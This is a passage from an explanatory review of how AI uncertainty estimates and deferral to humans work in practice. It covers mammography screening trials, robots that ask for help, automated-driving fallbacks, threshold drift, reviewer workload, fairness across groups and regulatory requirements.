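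The best randomised evidence comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, in which an AI's estimate of cancer risk determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and 44% less reading work. A high cancer score is not the same as high uncertainty, since the AI can be nearly certain that a tumour is malignant. The trial supports using a model's score to direct doctors' attention, but it did not test deferring cases based on uncertainty.

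Many other medical studies stop at showing that uncertainty correlates with error. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* used Monte Carlo dropout on spinal scans and found that 2.1% of pixels were wrong in the least uncertain third and 18.4% in the most uncertain third. This ranking is useful, but no doctor acted on it. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* found that abstaining made the remaining predictions more reliable even when the type of image changed, and proposes studying what doctors do with the deferred cases as a next step.

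### Cars and robots

A robot often has to decide within seconds, and its own actions affect what it sees next. Tests on recorded images, such as Lafage and colleagues' street scenes, measure whether uncertain pixels are more often wrong, but not whether a car would have braked in time or how often it would have braked unnecessarily. Rus has studied the reliability of autonomous driving with funding from Toyota since 2018, but MIT News reports no results from that work.

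Requests for help are easier to study in slower tasks. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) tested them with a language model that proposes several next steps for a robot. Conformal prediction keeps the steps that are plausible enough. If one step remains, the robot takes it, and otherwise it asks a person to choose. For example, the robot should ask if it is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. In simulations and on real robots, the share of tasks completed was close to the chosen target. The risk estimate affected outcomes because it determined when the robot got help. But the tasks were household-style chores in which the robot could wait for an answer, and the guarantee of meeting the target assumes that the person picks the right option.

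On a motorway, handing control to the driver can take too long to be useful. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the driver generally has at least 10 seconds to respond to a request to take over before the car begins an emergency stop. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 360 metres in that time, so when the risk estimate is high for an object 50 metres ahead, the car itself has to brake or steer.

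Engineers design a *safe fallback state* for when the estimated risk is too high, such as stopping at the roadside or, for an aircraft, abandoning a landing and going around. The decision rule should account for the harm the fallback itself can do. If stopping in a live traffic lane carries a penalty of 50 instead of 5, the threshold for stopping rises from 5% to 50%, and the car should tolerate much more uncertainty before stopping. For systems with no harmless way to stop, a risk estimate is most useful before the task begins.

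### Confident errors and changed conditions

No threshold catches an error that the system reports as low risk. The 20 cancers tagged as normal in Germany were such errors, and radiologists found them only because they were still reading every case. If nobody reviews the accepted cases, the number of errors among them remains unknown. A hospital can have reviewers check a random sample, but the system is designed to make confident errors rare. If 1 in 500 accepted cases is wrong, reviewers who check 1,000 will find about two errors.

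Separate runtime monitors, like those proposed for the runway system, can help because an image that fools the network may still fail another check, but each extra monitor adds false alarms. An attacker can hide a harmful input from the risk estimate, or push so many harmless inputs over the threshold that reviewers fall behind.

Conditions may change after deployment even without an attacker. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues installed Google's mammography AI at 12 London sites in 2023, without letting it affect patients' care (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). They had set its threshold using images from 2016.

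| Screening service | AI recall rate, original threshold | AI recall rate, new threshold | First human reader, same two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 6.7% | 3.8% and 4.7% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 10.0% | 5.3% and 4.7% |

The AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so the AI ranked examinations as well as before, and only the old threshold had stopped working. The AI's recall rate had also differed between scanners in the older data, at 10.9% for women imaged on a newer model and 6.3% for those imaged on its predecessor.

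The researchers noticed the problem and reset the threshold after about two weeks, which is a good argument for monitoring and recalibration. But recall rates are available at once, while some missed cancers are found only at the next screening, three years later. A hospital that raises the threshold to reduce recalls could miss more cancers and not find out for years. The 9,266 examinations in the London test included only 73 cancers. If the AI's true sensitivity were 90%, an estimate based on 73 cancers would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

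### When reviewers have too much to do

Deferral can save time for some people while adding work for others. In a simulation by Kelly and colleagues, replacing the second of two human readers with the AI cut initial human readings by 46% but increased the readings needed to settle disagreements by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time still fell by 32%. Some screening services let radiographers do initial readings but not settle disagreements, so the extra work would go to the scarcer specialists.

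A fixed threshold ignores how many cases reviewers can handle. Suppose a hospital's system refers 1,200 cases a day and reviewers can handle 500. They should take the riskiest 500, and if the least risky of these has a 9% chance of error, the working threshold is 9%, whatever the original threshold was. The hospital can then hire reviewers, improve the model or accept the extra errors. Each referral also has a greater downside as the queue grows, because patients wait longer.

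Reviewers may also rely on the system's output. In the German study, the median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those with no tag. Spending less time is sensible if the tags are right, but it makes a wrong tag harder to notice. The safety net partly avoids this problem by showing its alert only after the radiologist has made an independent judgement.

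### Who receives the remaining errors

Deferral can raise average accuracy and still leave some groups worse off. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, each containing a misleading clue. In the X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors often drain with a chest tube. A network can learn to look for the tube and then do badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

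Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the networks answered fewer cases, but on CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour, accuracy for the worst group fell. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to softmax confidence.

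Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin*, which is the network's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of that confidence when its answer is wrong. Suppose the margins in three groups are normally distributed, with means of 1, 0.25 and −0.25 and a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the system answers only when its confidence is at least 1.

| Accuracy if it answers everything | Share answered | Accuracy on answered cases |
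|---|---|---|
| 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 60% | 33% | 68% |
| 40% | 33% | 32% |

The first group gains the most. In the third group, most of the confident answers are wrong, so removing the uncertain ones lowers accuracy, and a stricter threshold would lower it further.

As a remedy, they trained the network to be about equally accurate for every group before any deferral. Deferral then improved accuracy for all groups. This training needs group labels, as does the easier first step of measuring errors and referrals by group at the chosen threshold.

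Deferral does not always have this effect. In the German study, cancer detection rose by between 12% and 23% in every subgroup of age, breast density and screening round. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic disparities by ethnicity or deprivation, but some of their subgroups had too few cancers for a firm conclusion. In the Dutch study, younger women with dense breasts got uncertain scores more often, so people would read more of their images. This may help these women if the radiologists are good at such cases, but it may hurt them if the queue is long.

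### What regulators ask for

Regulators mostly set requirements for the whole system, including its users, rather than for the risk estimate. The non-binding *Good Machine Learning Practice* principles, which the American, Canadian and British medical-device regulators published in 2021, call for testing the combined performance of people and AI, telling users about known limitations, and monitoring models after deployment.

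The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard or override its output, and help those people stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

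The road vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by a system's limitations rather than by a fault, which fits a network that misinterprets a scene with high confidence. UN Regulation 157 requires an automated lane-keeping system to detect when it must hand control back to the driver, but leaves the method to the manufacturer. Neither document sets a maximum calibration error or requires a risk estimate with every prediction. A developer can use risk estimates as evidence that the system can detect its limits, but must still show that the whole system is safe.

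In practice, local rules may matter more than the quality of the risk estimates. According to Kelly and colleagues, England's breast screening programme requires two human readers, so a hospital cannot yet replace one with an AI. The programme's software also requires a reason for each recall, which the AI did not supply.

### Uncertainty that resists a number

Chow's rule requires a probability and two costs, which may not be available for some professional decisions. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor whose patient comes in often with vague, changing complaints that might indicate domestic abuse. An AI could estimate the chance of various illnesses, but the doctor also has to decide whether to ask about abuse directly, given the danger to the patient, and what to write in the record.

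More data would not necessarily settle those questions. Delacroix and colleagues distinguish epistemic uncertainty from *hermeneutic* uncertainty, where people can reasonably interpret the same situation differently. They worry that a system that reports only percentages will draw attention to the measurable part of a case and, over time, weaken the skills doctors use for the rest. They suggest replacing the score with a message that the pattern of visits warrants attention to the family's situation and more time for the patient to talk. Doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would decide together when such messages appear and how to word them.

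The paper presents an argument and reports no trial, so it is unknown whether such messages would help doctors or patients. They would also still need a threshold for when to appear, because doctors will soon ignore a message shown for every patient with vague complaints. A risk estimate could trigger the message without being displayed itself.

The argument applies more strongly to the costs. The rule uses a cost of 100 for an error and 5 for a referral, but no dataset contains those figures. People will disagree, for good reasons, about the cost of a missed case of abuse or a question that puts a patient in danger. A hospital that sets a threshold takes a position on that disagreement, even if its engineers thought they were only tuning a model.
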